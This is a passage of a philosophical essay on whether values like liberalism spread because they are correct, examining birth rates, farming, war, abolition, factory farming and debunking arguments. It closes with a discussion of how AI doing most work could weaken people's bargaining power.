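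A value that spreads even though its holders have fewer children must have some other advantage, and Huemer could say that this advantage is its truth. The advantage has to be fairly strong. If half the population has 1.6 children per couple and the other half 2.1, the first half must win over about one in eight of the other half's children in each generation to keep its share of the population. But the norm of having one or two children has spread against the same disadvantage, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's total utilitarian would count it as a great mistake. When a value spreads despite lower birth rates, this shows that people found it attractive or that someone imposed it, and either can happen to a value that is wrong.

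Births could also reverse the liberal trend without anyone finding a flaw in liberal values. If the Haredim become a majority in Israel, Huemer could reasonably deny that this is evidence for their beliefs, because most of that majority would have grown up with those beliefs. By the same reasoning, a liberal majority is evidence for liberal values only to the extent that people adopted them by considering the alternatives. Most people in liberal countries today were brought up liberal.

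## Have the values that helped societies win also been the better ones?

For most of the last two centuries, the liberal countries were also the rich, safe and powerful ones, so nearly every explanation of the liberal trend fits that period. Cases in which success and good treatment did not go together are a better test. One began about 12,000 years ago, when some foragers became farmers.

### How farmers displaced foragers

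Almost everyone lived in small mobile bands 15,000 years ago, according to *The economics of early inequality*. By 5,000 years ago, Mesopotamia and Egypt had states whose elites controlled the land and inherited their privileges. Mobile foragers had few ways to build such power because they stored little food, and anyone could hunt, gather and get a weapon.

Better food may not explain why people accepted the change, because early farming seems to have produced less food per hour of work than foraging. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that foraging produced about 1,660 kilocalories an hour and growing cereals about 1,040, counting the time spent grinding grain and growing the part of the crop that farmers lose in storage or keep as seed. At those rates, a person who needs 2,500 kilocalories a day would have to forage for an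 hour and a half or farm for almost two and a half hours. The figures are rough because they come from a small number of recent foragers and hand-tool farmers. But most of the likely errors make early farming look more productive than it was, since recent farmers had metal tools and much better seed.

A band could still gain by planting a little, because it would give up only its least productive foraging. It is harder to explain why people went on to farm full time. Bowles suggests that a few groups did so where local conditions favoured it and then outgrew the others. Settled families can raise children more easily, and people with grain and livestock to defend have reason to arm themselves.

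Suppose 100 farmers live beside 1,000 foragers, and the farmers increase by half a percent a year while the foragers' numbers stay the same. After 500 years there are about 1,200 farmers, so they outnumber the foragers even if no forager ever envied them. If the two groups fight over land, the farmers will probably win.

Skeletons suggest that early farmers were less healthy as well as harder worked. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to the prediction, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers who lived before them, perhaps because of poor food or disease in childhood. Adjusting more fully for ancestry shrank the difference to 2.8 cm, which chance could explain. Only 23 of the skeletons dated from before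 farming. The contrast may have been weaker elsewhere, since *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes many regions where foragers and farmers differed less in body size and disease.

Farming may also have brought more violence. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* argues that violence in the region became more frequent and that people began to attack fortified settlements and kill on a larger scale, though it concedes that nobody can yet compare the rates directly. Mobile foragers also fight wars, according to *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*. In small societies without states, war usually takes the form of raids on other groups' camps, which make little distinction between fighters and everyone else.

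Most of these early European farmers lived in villages, long before the region had large states, so state rule cannot explain why they were short. Europeans grew taller again, relative to the height their DNA predicts, in the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. In most societies wealth inequality rose as people relied more on producing food, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, but farming did not always lead to steep inequality. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* finds that ploughs and draught animals did not increase inequality there as they may have done in Mesopotamia. Farmers could displace foragers by having more children, but the spread of hierarchical states therefore needs a further explanation.

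### War and the growth of states

Cofnas thinks hierarchical, militaristic farming societies multiplied because they beat their competitors. Turchin, Currie and colleagues tested a similar idea with a simulation in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013). They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 km on a side and put an independent society in every square that had farming. Each society could acquire norms and institutions that help very large groups cooperate. The paper's examples include trust between ethnic groups, professional officials, schools and world religions. Because these take resources to maintain, societies in the simulation lost them more easily than they gained them.

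War had the opposite effect. Larger societies with more of these norms were more likely to win, and the victor's norms might then replace those in a conquered square. In real history, this could happen because the inhabitants converted or because the victors killed or expelled them. Chariots and cavalry, which spread outward from the Eurasian grasslands, made this replacement more likely.

Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation's results with maps of every state larger than 100,000 square km between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where large states arose, but only 16% when it left out the spread of military technology. The 65% figure comes from favourable settings, though a broad range of settings explained about half or more. The simulation contains only farming societies, so it does not cover how foragers lost their land.

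*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible causes of the growth of states in 373 societies, the earliest from 9600 BCE. Farming and warfare predicted how large and how elaborately governed a society would be a century later, while trade, irrigation and public works did not. The strongest predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. By a rough calculation from the study's equation, their arrival raises the size at which societies level off more than tenfold. Stateless people on the grasslands invented mounted warfare, so large states cannot have been its cause. The largest empires in each major region of Eurasia appeared three or four centuries after cavalry arrived there.

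Both studies rely on records with many gaps, and the field has few independent checks. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity. Six of them use the Seshat databank, as the 2022 study does, so an error in the databank could affect most of the eight.

The 2022 study is also better evidence that war favoured organisation than that it favoured oppression. Its measure of hierarchy counts levels of officials, military ranks and settlements, so a modern democracy would score highly too. Class divisions and human sacrifice, which rulers may have used to frighten their subjects, had at most weak and inconsistent effects on a society's later growth. It isn't obvious that an army needs slaves as well as officers and people to collect grain. War also favoured some things that are good by Huemer's standards, such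 as trust between ethnic groups.

Still, for several thousand years most societies moved away from equality, some of them independently. The Aztecs and Incas built hierarchical, conquering states without contact with Eurasia. If agreement between societies that never met were enough to show that a value is correct, the case for hierarchy would be stronger than the case for liberalism, which spread among countries that traded, fought and read one another's books. Huemer can answer that conquest explains the spread of hierarchy, and that the people who defended it usually benefited from it. That is a good answer, but he must then apply the same test to liberal values wherever liberal countries won wars or grew rich.

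### Have liberal societies been winning since?

Liberal institutions might also help a country win, if people fight and work harder when they have rights. Reiter and Stam's research supports the claim about fighting. The political scientist Michael Desch objects that many of the democracies' victories are weak evidence that democracy helps countries win, because the democracies were much stronger than their enemies or had powerful dictatorships as allies. The clearest example is the Second World War, in which most of the German soldiers who died were killed on the eastern front. Stalin's dictatorship therefore did much to bring democracy to West Germany, while it imposed its own system on East Germany.

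The evidence that democracy helps growth is better but still mixed. Acemoglu and Robinson, who had found that rising income does not make countries democratic, later concluded with Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo that becoming democratic does make countries richer over the following decades. They took account of how each economy had been doing beforehand, because countries often become democratic after a slump. The slump can make democracy look bad for growth, and an ordinary recovery can make it look good. Ruck and colleagues, by contrast, found that democracy did not predict later income. Both results could be right if democracy helps, but much less than other things that make countries rich.

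Even a real advantage of this kind might not lead other countries to copy democracy. Suppose democracy adds half a percentage point to a country's annual growth. After 25 years, the country is about 13% richer than it would have been under a dictator. A poor dictatorship that grows by 8% a year becomes almost seven times as rich in the same period, mostly because it started far behind. A government looking for a model to copy is likely to notice the dictatorship.

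South Korea and Taiwan grew very fast under dictators, and China's income per head has risen more than twentyfold since 1978 under one-party rule. South Korea and Taiwan later became democracies, as Inglehart would expect. China has not, although it is now richer than South Korea was in 1987, when South Korea held free elections. Dictators have also caused some of the worst economic disasters, including the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, so a country that copies autocracy because of its successes is ignoring many failures.

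So it is hard to say that liberal countries have won because they are liberal, but they have done well enough that other governments want to resemble them, at least in public. Forethought points out that most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. A dictator who doesn't believe in elections may still stage one if he thinks his subjects or foreign governments believe in them. But doing so may also teach people that a government needs their consent, and they may later hold him to that.

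### If the wars had ended differently

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a Soviet victory in the Cold War, like a German victory, might have made modern values much more authoritarian. Cofnas would expect majorities to keep resisting whoever ruled them.

Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia spent about forty years under the kind of government that a Soviet victory in the Cold War might have spread more widely, with one-party rule, censorship and socialist schooling. When Moscow stopped using troops to keep their rulers in power, people demanded elections, and all three countries had held competitive ones by the middle of 1990. Decades of teaching had not removed the wish to have a say in government, which counts against the idea that people simply conform to whatever the dominant power believes.

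The fall of communism in Eastern Europe doesn't show that a Soviet victory would have made no difference, because these countries had a rich and free Western Europe next door. Many Poles and Czechs could compare their lives with those of West Germans. If the Soviet Union had won, they would have had nobody to compare themselves with. China also shows how much depends on force. In the spring of 1989, Chinese students demanded political reform, and the government sent in the army. The protesters in Beijing and Leipzig wanted some of the same things, and the different outcomes had a lot to do with the soldiers' orders.

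The outcome of the wars would matter less if people's values depended mainly on how rich they are. In *Most Progress Not In Morals*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that attitudes that naturally vary with wealth explain recent trends much better than moral learning does. He finds it implausible that humans suddenly learned how to learn about norms after a million years of evolution. This objection is weak, because people also learned how to do chemistry rather suddenly after all that time. His claim about wealth is stronger, but China's wealth has so far not made its government liberal, so the victor's politics still matter.

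A different victor would probably have changed the laws of many countries for decades, but changed their people's values less. The wish not to be bullied seems to survive almost any government. Other liberal values probably depend more on who writes the laws and schoolbooks, because most people have no direct stake in them. It is easier to imagine workers in a victorious Germany eventually winning the vote than campaigning for the rights of the peoples Germany had conquered.

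### Abolition at a loss

Anyone who thinks values spread by making groups succeed needs to explain why countries sometimes adopt expensive ones. The standard example is Britain's campaign against the slave trade, which Kaufmann and Pape estimate cost 1.8% of national income a year. If Britain would have kept only a quarter of the business they count as lost without the campaign, the cost falls to about 0.5% a year.

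That lost business was valuable only if slavery was still profitable. British colonies still led the world in sugar shortly before the ban, and slavery was profitable elsewhere much later. Planters in the American South were paying very high prices for slaves just before the Civil War, so they probably expected slavery to keep making money. The British government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation when it freed their slaves in the 1830s.

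Slavery can be profitable for planters and still bad for their country. A planter profits because he doesn't pay for the labour, while enslaved people lose their wages and freedom and have little reason to learn a trade or improve the work. By 1860 the states that would fight for the Union had more than twice the population of the future Confederacy and most of the country's factories, and most immigrants had settled in the free states. The Union won the Civil War, so a defender of the group-success view can cite it as evidence, though the North's advantages also came from its climate, ports and coal.

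Britain's case is different because the slave trade was making the country money, so Parliament evidently did not end it to enrich Britain. But the loss did little to weaken Britain against its rivals. A cost of 1.8% of income lowers income without necessarily slowing its growth, so if the economy was growing by 2% a year, the campaign left Britain about eleven months behind where it would have been. Competition between groups removes an expensive norm only when the expense is large enough to affect who wins, so a strong country can act on its moral beliefs, whether they are right or wrong.

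This fits Huemer's account, in which people act on a moral belief even when they lose by it. It fits Cofnas's explanation about as well, since sympathy for the enslaved can also make voters accept a loss. To decide between the two, we would need to know why the abolitionists sympathised with Africans most of them had never met. Kaufmann and Pape's answer is that Dissenters were attacking corruption at home, but this does not support either account very strongly.

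### Factory farming

Enslaved people could revolt, escape and describe what had happened to them. The philosopher Peter Railton thought this kind of power mattered. Cofnas reports that Railton expected societies, over the long run and with setbacks, to take account of groups "capable of some degree of mobilization". Women are an example. Cofnas argues, against Buchanan and Powell's theory, that men's oppression of women never came from seeing them as dangerous outsiders. Men could ignore what women wanted because women had less power, and women changed this partly by organising.

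Chickens will never do so, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025, on their figures, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, or eight or nine for every person alive. Most are chickens, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, this is a moral catastrophe by the standards of anyone who thinks that animal suffering matters much. Factory farming developed during the century in which women, colonised peoples and black Americans won most of their rights.

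Rising wealth has had mixed effects on animals. Concern for them has grown, as the security view would suggest, but meat consumption has also risen enormously because more people can afford it. Competition favours the cheapest farming methods. A farmer who gives his hens more room has higher costs than his neighbour, and a country that requires more room may end up importing eggs from one that doesn't. Some laws have changed anyway. The European Union has banned the barest cages for laying hens since 2012, so a group can gain some protection without being able to demand it, as Buchanan and Powell maintain.

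Factory farming is an awkward case for Huemer, who has argued against buying factory-farmed meat. He could point out that slavery lasted for thousands of years before anyone organised a campaign against it, whereas factory farming is less than a century old and already has many critics. But factory farming grew from nothing to 70 billion victims a year while its critics made their case, and slavery did not grow like that while people campaigned against it. So factory farming does not yet support the claim that moral insight is a strong force.

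If people give up factory farming while its meat is still cheaper than anything comparable, that would be good evidence that concern for victims can change a society without pressure from the victims themselves, and Huemer and Cofnas could both cite it as support. If factory farming disappears only after someone sells a cheaper substitute, its history will look more like Pleasants's account of slavery, in which the moral argument succeeded once people had a workable alternative.

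### The cases compared

The table shows what we would expect in each case under four explanations. Differences in birth rates have no column because they mattered mainly in the spread of farming, where they helped one group outgrow another.

| Case | Values spread because they are correct | Self-interest and empathy | Group success | Security and wealth | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
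| Farming and the first states | Fairer societies gain ground, though bias may delay them | Majorities resist, but armies can hold them down | Larger and better organised societies win, whether or not life in them is good | Hardship and danger keep people illiberal | Farmers displaced foragers, and war spread large hierarchical states |
| Democracies since 1945 | Democracy spreads even where dictatorships prosper | Democracy spreads where majorities gain power | Democracies outfight or outgrow their rivals | Countries become democratic as they grow rich | Democracies did well, but some dictatorships grew faster, and China grew rich without becoming democratic |
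| The end of Soviet control | People still want freedom after decades of contrary teaching | People still resist being bullied | Countries copy their richer neighbours | Demand for freedom depends on living conditions | Eastern Europe held free elections, while China's army ended the protests there |
| Britain and the slave trade | Reformers can win even at a loss | Sympathy can win even at a loss | Britain gains by abolition, or loses too little to matter | Opposition to slavery grows with prosperity | Britain gave up profitable business and remained the strongest naval power |
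| Factory farming | Concern grows and eventually reduces the suffering | Concern grows, mostly for animals that people see | The cheapest methods spread | Concern grows with wealth | Concern grew and some laws changed, but the number of animals killed rose to more than 70 billion a year |

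## Does winning by success count against a value?

Societies that treated people well have sometimes won and sometimes lost, as the cases from early farming to factory farming show. But suppose historians established that honesty toward strangers spread only because the groups that valued it grew richer and won their wars. A merchant who has always believed in honesty might wonder whether she should trust that belief less. She has learned why she and her neighbours think cheating is wrong, but nobody has given her an argument that it is fine.

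### The debunking argument

A debunking argument uses the origin of a belief as a reason to doubt it. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives a general form that covers many such arguments, including the argument from natural selection in the first section. If a process explains why someone holds a belief (the causal premise), and that process does not track the truth (the epistemic premise), the person has no justification for the belief.

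The merchant's belief would then be like the reading on the stuck thermometer, which may be right but gives no reason to think it is. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) finds the same step in disputes about colour, religion, mathematics and time, where arguments move from what explains a belief to doubt about whether it is justified.

### The Darwinian dilemma

The best-known debunking argument against moral realism, from the philosopher Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), begins with the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures that saw danger to their lives as a reason in favour of an action would soon have died out. People almost everywhere value their own survival, put their own children first and return favours. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they did not father,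 we would probably think differently about infanticide.

A realist then has to say whether natural selection is related to the moral truth. Street argues that if it isn't, our values are like a boat that sets out for Bermuda and drifts with the wind and tides. It might land there, but only by luck. The realist can answer that people also reason about their values, as a sailor can steer by a compass. Street replies that people can test a value only against other values they hold, and selection influenced those too.

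Realists can instead claim that our ancestors survived partly because they grasped moral truths. Street thinks our moral judgements are better explained by the useful behaviour they prompted. The judgement that we should return a favour, for example, connects a situation with a useful response, somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants because they did so, whether or not the judgement was true. Her explanation needs no moral facts, and it also accounts for judgements that many realists now reject, such as the common belief that outsiders deserve worse treatment.

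An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, so selection favoured accurate beliefs about fires. Moral facts of the kind Huemer believes in cause nothing, so selection could not have favoured accurate beliefs about them in the same way. Realists who identify goodness with natural facts, such as people's health, seem better off, because those facts do affect survival. Street thinks this only postpones the problem, since these realists must still explain how people came to pick the right natural facts to call good. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation all fail, and that it is less implausible than most people assume.

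### From genes to groups

Street is mainly concerned with tendencies that people inherit genetically, but people pass on honesty toward strangers largely by teaching it. Parfit thought this difference might matter. He wrote that a belief's having helped a community survive and flourish does not in itself cast doubt on the belief.

Cofnas replies that natural selection can work without genes. It needs only variation that affects survival or reproduction and some way for offspring to come to resemble their parents, such as teaching. If honest villages grow while dishonest ones die out, honesty becomes more common, and this can be explained without mentioning whether honesty is right. If genetic selection undermines a moral belief, selection between villages undermines it too.

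This is a good reply to Parfit, but it doesn't follow that success discredits every belief it spreads. Groups with accurate beliefs about iron and navigation also did better than their rivals, and nobody doubts those beliefs for that reason, because their accuracy is part of why the groups succeeded. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, also point out a problem with a sweeping version of the argument. Natural selection presumably influenced our ideas about what counts as good evidence, and someone who rejected those ideas would have no way to argue for anything.

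Street allows that a similar dilemma could use any cause of our values, not just natural selection, if two conditions hold. The cause must have had enough influence to put most of our values in doubt, and the best explanation of its influence must not involve moral truth. Group success often meets the second condition. For example, honesty makes trade cheaper whether or not people have a duty to be honest.

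It is harder to say whether group success had enough influence to count against a value, especially a liberal one. Groups grew and died out too slowly to explain the changes of the last two centuries, and people also changed their minds because of arguments, sympathy or safer lives. Even if imitation of rich countries explains half of the support for religious toleration in some country, the rest may have a better source. A debunker therefore has to make the historical case for each value separately.

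Levy and Levy complain that most philosophers simply assume the causal premise, and they think the evidence for the leading evolutionary versions is poor. In one version, the philosopher Richard Joyce argues that humans evolved a special moral sense. Some of the support came from studies in which American children of about three already distinguished moral rules from conventions. In later studies, people in different countries drew the line in different places, and some young people did not draw it until their late teens.

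Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, defends a weaker premise, that selection gave people biases that make some moral beliefs more likely than others. His main example is incest. Unrelated children who grew up together in communal groups on Israeli kibbutzim hardly ever married or had sexual relationships with one another, although nobody forbade it. Dale takes this as a sign of an inherited aversion to childhood companions, an interpretation that Cofnas disputes. Even if Dale is right, the aversion does not determine which relatives a society forbids people to marry. Bedouins of the Arabian Peninsula encourage marriage between first cousins, while the medieval Church forbade it even between sixth cousins, so debunking the Church's rule requires studying the Church.

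### What it means to miss the truth

On one interpretation of the epistemic premise, a process fails to track the truth when people would have held the belief even if it had been false. The stuck thermometer fails in this way. But the test gives no useful answer for basic moral claims if they are necessarily true. Suppose gratuitous cruelty is wrong and could not have been otherwise. Asking what people would believe if it were fine is then like asking what mathematicians would believe if 7 were not prime. On the usual logic of "if" statements, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so it would be true both that people would still condemn cruelty and that they would not.

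The test is also too strict for ordinary beliefs. Someone who left ice cubes in the sun on a hot afternoon knows an hour later, without looking, that they have melted. If they had somehow not melted, she would still think they had.

For such reasons Cofnas prefers to say that a process does not track the truth if we can fully explain the belief it produces without assuming that the belief is true. This avoids impossible suppositions, but a belief can be reasonable even if its truth did nothing to produce it, as long as something connects the two. For example, people expect the sun to rise tomorrow because of the sunrises they have seen, so we can explain their belief without mentioning tomorrow's sunrise. The belief is still reasonable because the Earth's rotation explains both the past sunrises and the next one. A realist who accepts that values spread by making groups succeed needs a similar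 connection between success and goodness.

### When the same things are good and useful

The philosopher David Enoch has proposed that if survival is at least somewhat good, and natural selection favoured beliefs that promote survival, then our beliefs will tend to point toward something good, even though moral truths caused none of them. The same reasoning extends easily to groups, because health, trust and cooperation are good for people and also help a group to grow and defend itself. Sterelny and Fraser's view that true moral beliefs help people succeed is a version of this idea. Sauer reaches a similar position without relying on moral realism. He thinks the filters that decide which norms each generation passes on are "morally non-neutral", so that, for example, societies that grow larger tend to admit more people to the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms.

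Success is only a partial sign of goodness on this view, and it helps to know how a group succeeded. Suppose the people of one village trust one another to maintain the canal, so its harvests improve, fewer children go hungry, and it can feed more soldiers. Another village gets the same results by stealing its neighbours' grain. An observer who knows only that both villages are growing cannot tell which one steals. If she learns that outsiders are moving to the first village by choice, she has some evidence that life there is good, although they may have come only for the wages.

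Street could object that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. We think health and cooperation are good, but selection would have led us to think so whether or not they are. Cofnas mentions a similar point from Kahane (2014), that natural selection seems to have strongly influenced even our ideas of what makes a life go well. Skarsaune (2011) answers in *Darwin and moral realism* that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain basic claim about value is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma raises no new problem for them. For example, if health really is good, then selection pushed people toward a truth, and if it isn't, our values are badly wrong and a realist should say so.

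That reply will not help someone who wants to know which case she is in. But the merchant already has some moral beliefs, and the debunker also needs some idea of what is good before he can say that selection probably missed it. If the merchant already has reason to think that health and trust are good, learning that they also helped her ancestors does not take that reason away.

### How much a victory should change one's mind

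The rule for updating probabilities, used earlier to weigh the liberal trend as evidence for realism, also works for a single value. Imagine 100 values, half of them correct. If a correct value has an 80% chance of winning and a wrong one has a 20% chance, 40 correct values and 10 wrong ones win, so a winner is 80% likely to be correct. If the chances are 60% and 50%, 30 correct values and 25 wrong ones win, so a winner is only about 55% likely to be correct. The table adds two other possibilities and shows what happens if only one value in ten is correct to begin with.

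| Chance that a correct value wins | Chance that a wrong value wins | Chance that a winner is correct, starting from 50% | Chance that a winner is correct, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 7% |

Winning counts against a value only in the bottom row, where wrong values win more often than correct ones. That row may be right for rules about how to treat people too weak to resist, since a group can profit from robbing or enslaving them. For rules about trust within a group, the top two rows are more plausible. Nobody has counted values well enough to fill in the actual numbers. But so many illiberal states have benefited from armies and large harvests that, for values in general, the second row seems closer to the truth than the first.

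In the third row, success is no evidence either way. Suppose the merchant is 95% sure that honesty is right because it feels obvious to her, and she then learns that this feeling comes entirely from her ancestors' success. If success favours right and wrong values equally, the feeling is no evidence that honesty is right, and her confidence should rest on her other reasons. It could drop a lot, but what she learned is no reason to think honesty is wrong. Street would say she should start with very low confidence, because there are so many possible value judgements and most must be false. The merchant can reply that she has never taken most of them seriously.

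A value can also win more than once. If a correct value has a 60% chance of winning each contest and an incorrect one has a 50% chance, each separate victory multiplies the odds that the value is correct by 1.2, so it takes eight victories to raise the probability from 50% to above 80%. Countries copying one another's laws would not count as separate victories.

### Could the people who made the rules have seen the truth?

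Cofnas describes a way in which selection could have led people to moral truth directly. He draws on Boehm's theory that bands of foragers overthrew their bullies and kept punishing anyone who broke the band's rules. Men who had internalized the rules therefore tended to leave more descendants, and over many generations people evolved a conscience. Boehm calls this process social selection and thinks it began about 250,000 years ago, when humans came to depend on large game.

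Butchered bones from a site in the Middle East give the date some support. The cut marks on bones from about 400,000 years ago are chaotic, as if several people had hacked at the carcass from different sides. The marks from about 200,000 years ago look more like the work of one person sharing out the meat. This fits Boehm's theory, but a change in how people cut up meat is weak evidence of a political revolution.

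Social selection differs from natural selection because the people doing the selecting have a goal. Lions made gazelles faster by catching the slow ones, but without intending to. Foragers who punished a bully had an idea of how people should behave, even if they never thought about breeding better descendants. If they had recognised by reasoning that this idea was correct, their punishments would have produced a conscience that tracks moral truth. Cofnas calls this realist social selection. It should appeal to moral realists, because rules that protect autonomy and require people to share food look like the ones a person with some moral insight would make.

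Realist social selection also avoids a weakness in another proposal that Cofnas discusses. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that an evolutionary explanation of why a belief is common leaves open how each person acquires it. Selection might have led people to return favours by giving them the ability to see that they ought to. But returning favours would have been advantageous whether or not people ought to do it, so it would still be a coincidence that the useful belief was also true. Realist social selection involves no such coincidence, since people would have enforced the rules because they were true.

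Cofnas doubts that our ancestors made these rules by grasping moral truths, because the desires natural selection had given them were enough to produce the rules. Low-ranking primates tend to have fewer offspring, so our ancestors disliked being dominated. Hunters also knew they would sometimes come home with nothing, and a rule about sharing meat protected them on those days. A realist has to add that our ancestors also grasped moral truths, and that those truths happened to match their self-interest.

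The philosopher William FitzPatrick objects that debunkers win too easily when they tell a story without moral facts and prefer it because it is simpler. Cofnas answers that in this case both sides accept the same history and disagree only about motives. His answer works well against realists like Huemer but less well against the realism Arvan defends, which bases moral rules on people's long-term interests and so leaves no coincidence to explain. The foragers' rules covered outsiders poorly and varied greatly in how they treated women. Cofnas concedes that realists need not expect early humans to have got everything right, but we would expect these omissions if the men who made the rules were looking after themselves.

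### Genealogies that defend a value

The merchant may care less about whether her belief tracks a moral fact than about whether honesty is worth keeping. An account of where a value came from can help answer the second question, and it is called a vindicating genealogy if it gives a reason to keep the value.

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams explained truthfulness by its usefulness to a group. He imagined a small, simple society whose members depend on one another for information, because a person in one place can see things that people elsewhere can't. They will do better if they take care to form accurate beliefs and report them sincerely. But someone who values honesty only for its benefits will lie when lying benefits him more, and others will stop relying on him once they know this. The group benefits only if most people value truthfulness for its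 own sake. Williams thought that people could accept this explanation and go on valuing truthfulness, because it doesn't make the value look like a trick.

In *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), Matthieu Queloz calls accounts like this pragmatic genealogies. They begin with needs that almost any human group would have, then add the needs of particular societies to form a hypothesis about what a value does for the people who hold it. If those people still have the need that the value meets, they have a reason to keep it.

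Pragmatic genealogists and debunkers can therefore start from the same fact, that honest groups do better, and draw different conclusions without necessarily contradicting each other. Debunkers deny that a group's success is evidence of a moral fact, while Williams points out what people would lose if they gave up truthfulness.

A pragmatic genealogy can also show that a value is no longer useful. Where courts are weak, a reputation for violent revenge protects a man's property, which may partly explain the code of honour that led Aaron Burr to his duel. People with working courts can accept that the code was once useful and still be glad to lose it. It also matters whose need a value serves, since a rule of obedience may serve a king better than his subjects.

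Friedrich Nietzsche used origins to attack values. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he traced the praise of humility and pity to the resentment of the weak, who called their own weakness goodness and their masters' strength evil. He regarded the democratic movement of his time as the heir of Christianity, so belief in human equality was among his targets. But he did not think a bad origin was enough to condemn a value. He wrote in *The Gay Science* that even if a morality grew out of an error, this would leave the question of its value untouched. He judged a morality by whether it helped human beings flourish, and he thought the morality of humility and pity held back the most gifted.

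Williams and Nietzsche therefore both judge values by what they do for human life, but they differ about what a good life is. Cofnas's history of liberalism resembles Nietzsche's in outline, since in both the weak promote values that protect them from the strong. Most readers will find Cofnas's more reassuring, because they think people who don't want to be bullied have a reasonable complaint.

One might defend moral equality with a pragmatic genealogy, arguing that large societies of strangers need rules that nobody has a strong reason to resist. Such rules are a real benefit, but this benefit gives little reason to respect people whose resistance would do society no harm, such as a small and powerless minority or foreigners we never trade with. Liberals who think these people are moral equals need a reason other than the success of liberal societies.

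### Whether antirealists have anything to fear

According to Kahane, evolutionary debunking arguments assume that there are objective facts about value, which our beliefs could get wrong. Antirealists who deny this can accept that evolution shaped our values without doubting those values. Street, an antirealist, describes a view on which a person's judgement about what she has reason to do is true if it would survive careful comparison with her other values and with the ordinary facts. On this view, our dislike of broken bones survives that comparison, so it is true that breaking our bones is bad, even though selection gave us the dislike.

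People can still make mistakes on this view, and learning the origin of a belief can reveal one. Suppose a peasant believes he owes the king obedience, then learns that the king's ministers invented the duty to keep him quiet. If he hates being manipulated, he has a reason, by his own standards, to reconsider. A slaveholder who relies on a false theory that his slaves are naturally inferior makes a similar mistake. Debunking arguments like these don't require moral realism, but they work against a value only if it conflicts with something else the person believes or cares about.

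Antirealists do have a different problem with values that win by success. The winners' children grow up with the winners' values and use those values when they reflect. If a militaristic empire had conquered the world, its people's descendants might have had an outlook that was consistent, well informed and brutal. By the standard Street describes, they would have made no mistake. An antirealist could still condemn them by her own values and fight them, but she could not say that they had overlooked a fact. Anyone who wants to be able to say that has a reason to hope that realism is true, though the hope is not evidence for it.

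## Would competition among AI systems and AI-run institutions still favour good values?

Success may be weak evidence that a value is correct, but liberals have benefited from the success of liberal countries. Other governments wanted to resemble those countries, and even rulers who cared little about their subjects had reason to educate them and keep them healthy, because people were useful. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do most of the work, states and companies may compete as hard as ever without needing most people to be educated, healthy or willing to cooperate.

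### Why rulers needed their subjects

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they need human work to run. They suspect that this dependence on human work matters more, and that people overlook it because it has always existed.

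A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights because they wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army. They think the same need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. A state also needs clerks to apply its laws and police to keep order, and either group can refuse to do so.

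Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government needs its people less. A government that hardly taxes its people can use oil money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and its citizens tend to have less say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. So oil states may show that a government that needs its people little can avoid becoming democratic, but not that an established democracy will collapse when the need disappears.

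Rulers did not treat people well just because they needed their labour. Planters, for example, needed the labour of enslaved people and got it by whipping them. Workers were better protected if they did work that is hard to force, such as inventing or teaching, or if they could leave or fight back. The need for labour therefore explains good treatment only where success depended on people working willingly.

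### When the work no longer needs people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people at almost any mental task. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If most wages disappeared, people would lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their influence as customers.

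A ruler who cares only about revenue will build schools if educating a child costs him $100,000 and raises the taxes she pays over her lifetime by $150,000. If AI systems do most of the work she would have done, and her education adds only $30,000 in taxes, he loses $70,000 by educating her. Even if taxes on AI companies have made him so much richer that he can easily afford the schools, he no longer gains by building them.

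Forethought applies similar reasoning to values. If liberal and egalitarian views spread because societies that held them did better economically, the trend need not continue in a world where human labour has no economic value. If instead people came to believe in moral equality because they saw that it is true, as Huemer thinks, they would have no new reason to give it up. On Cofnas's account, majorities would still hate being bullied but could no longer resist by striking. On Inglehart's theory, the result would depend on income, since people with a generous state allowance might feel more secure than any generation before them.

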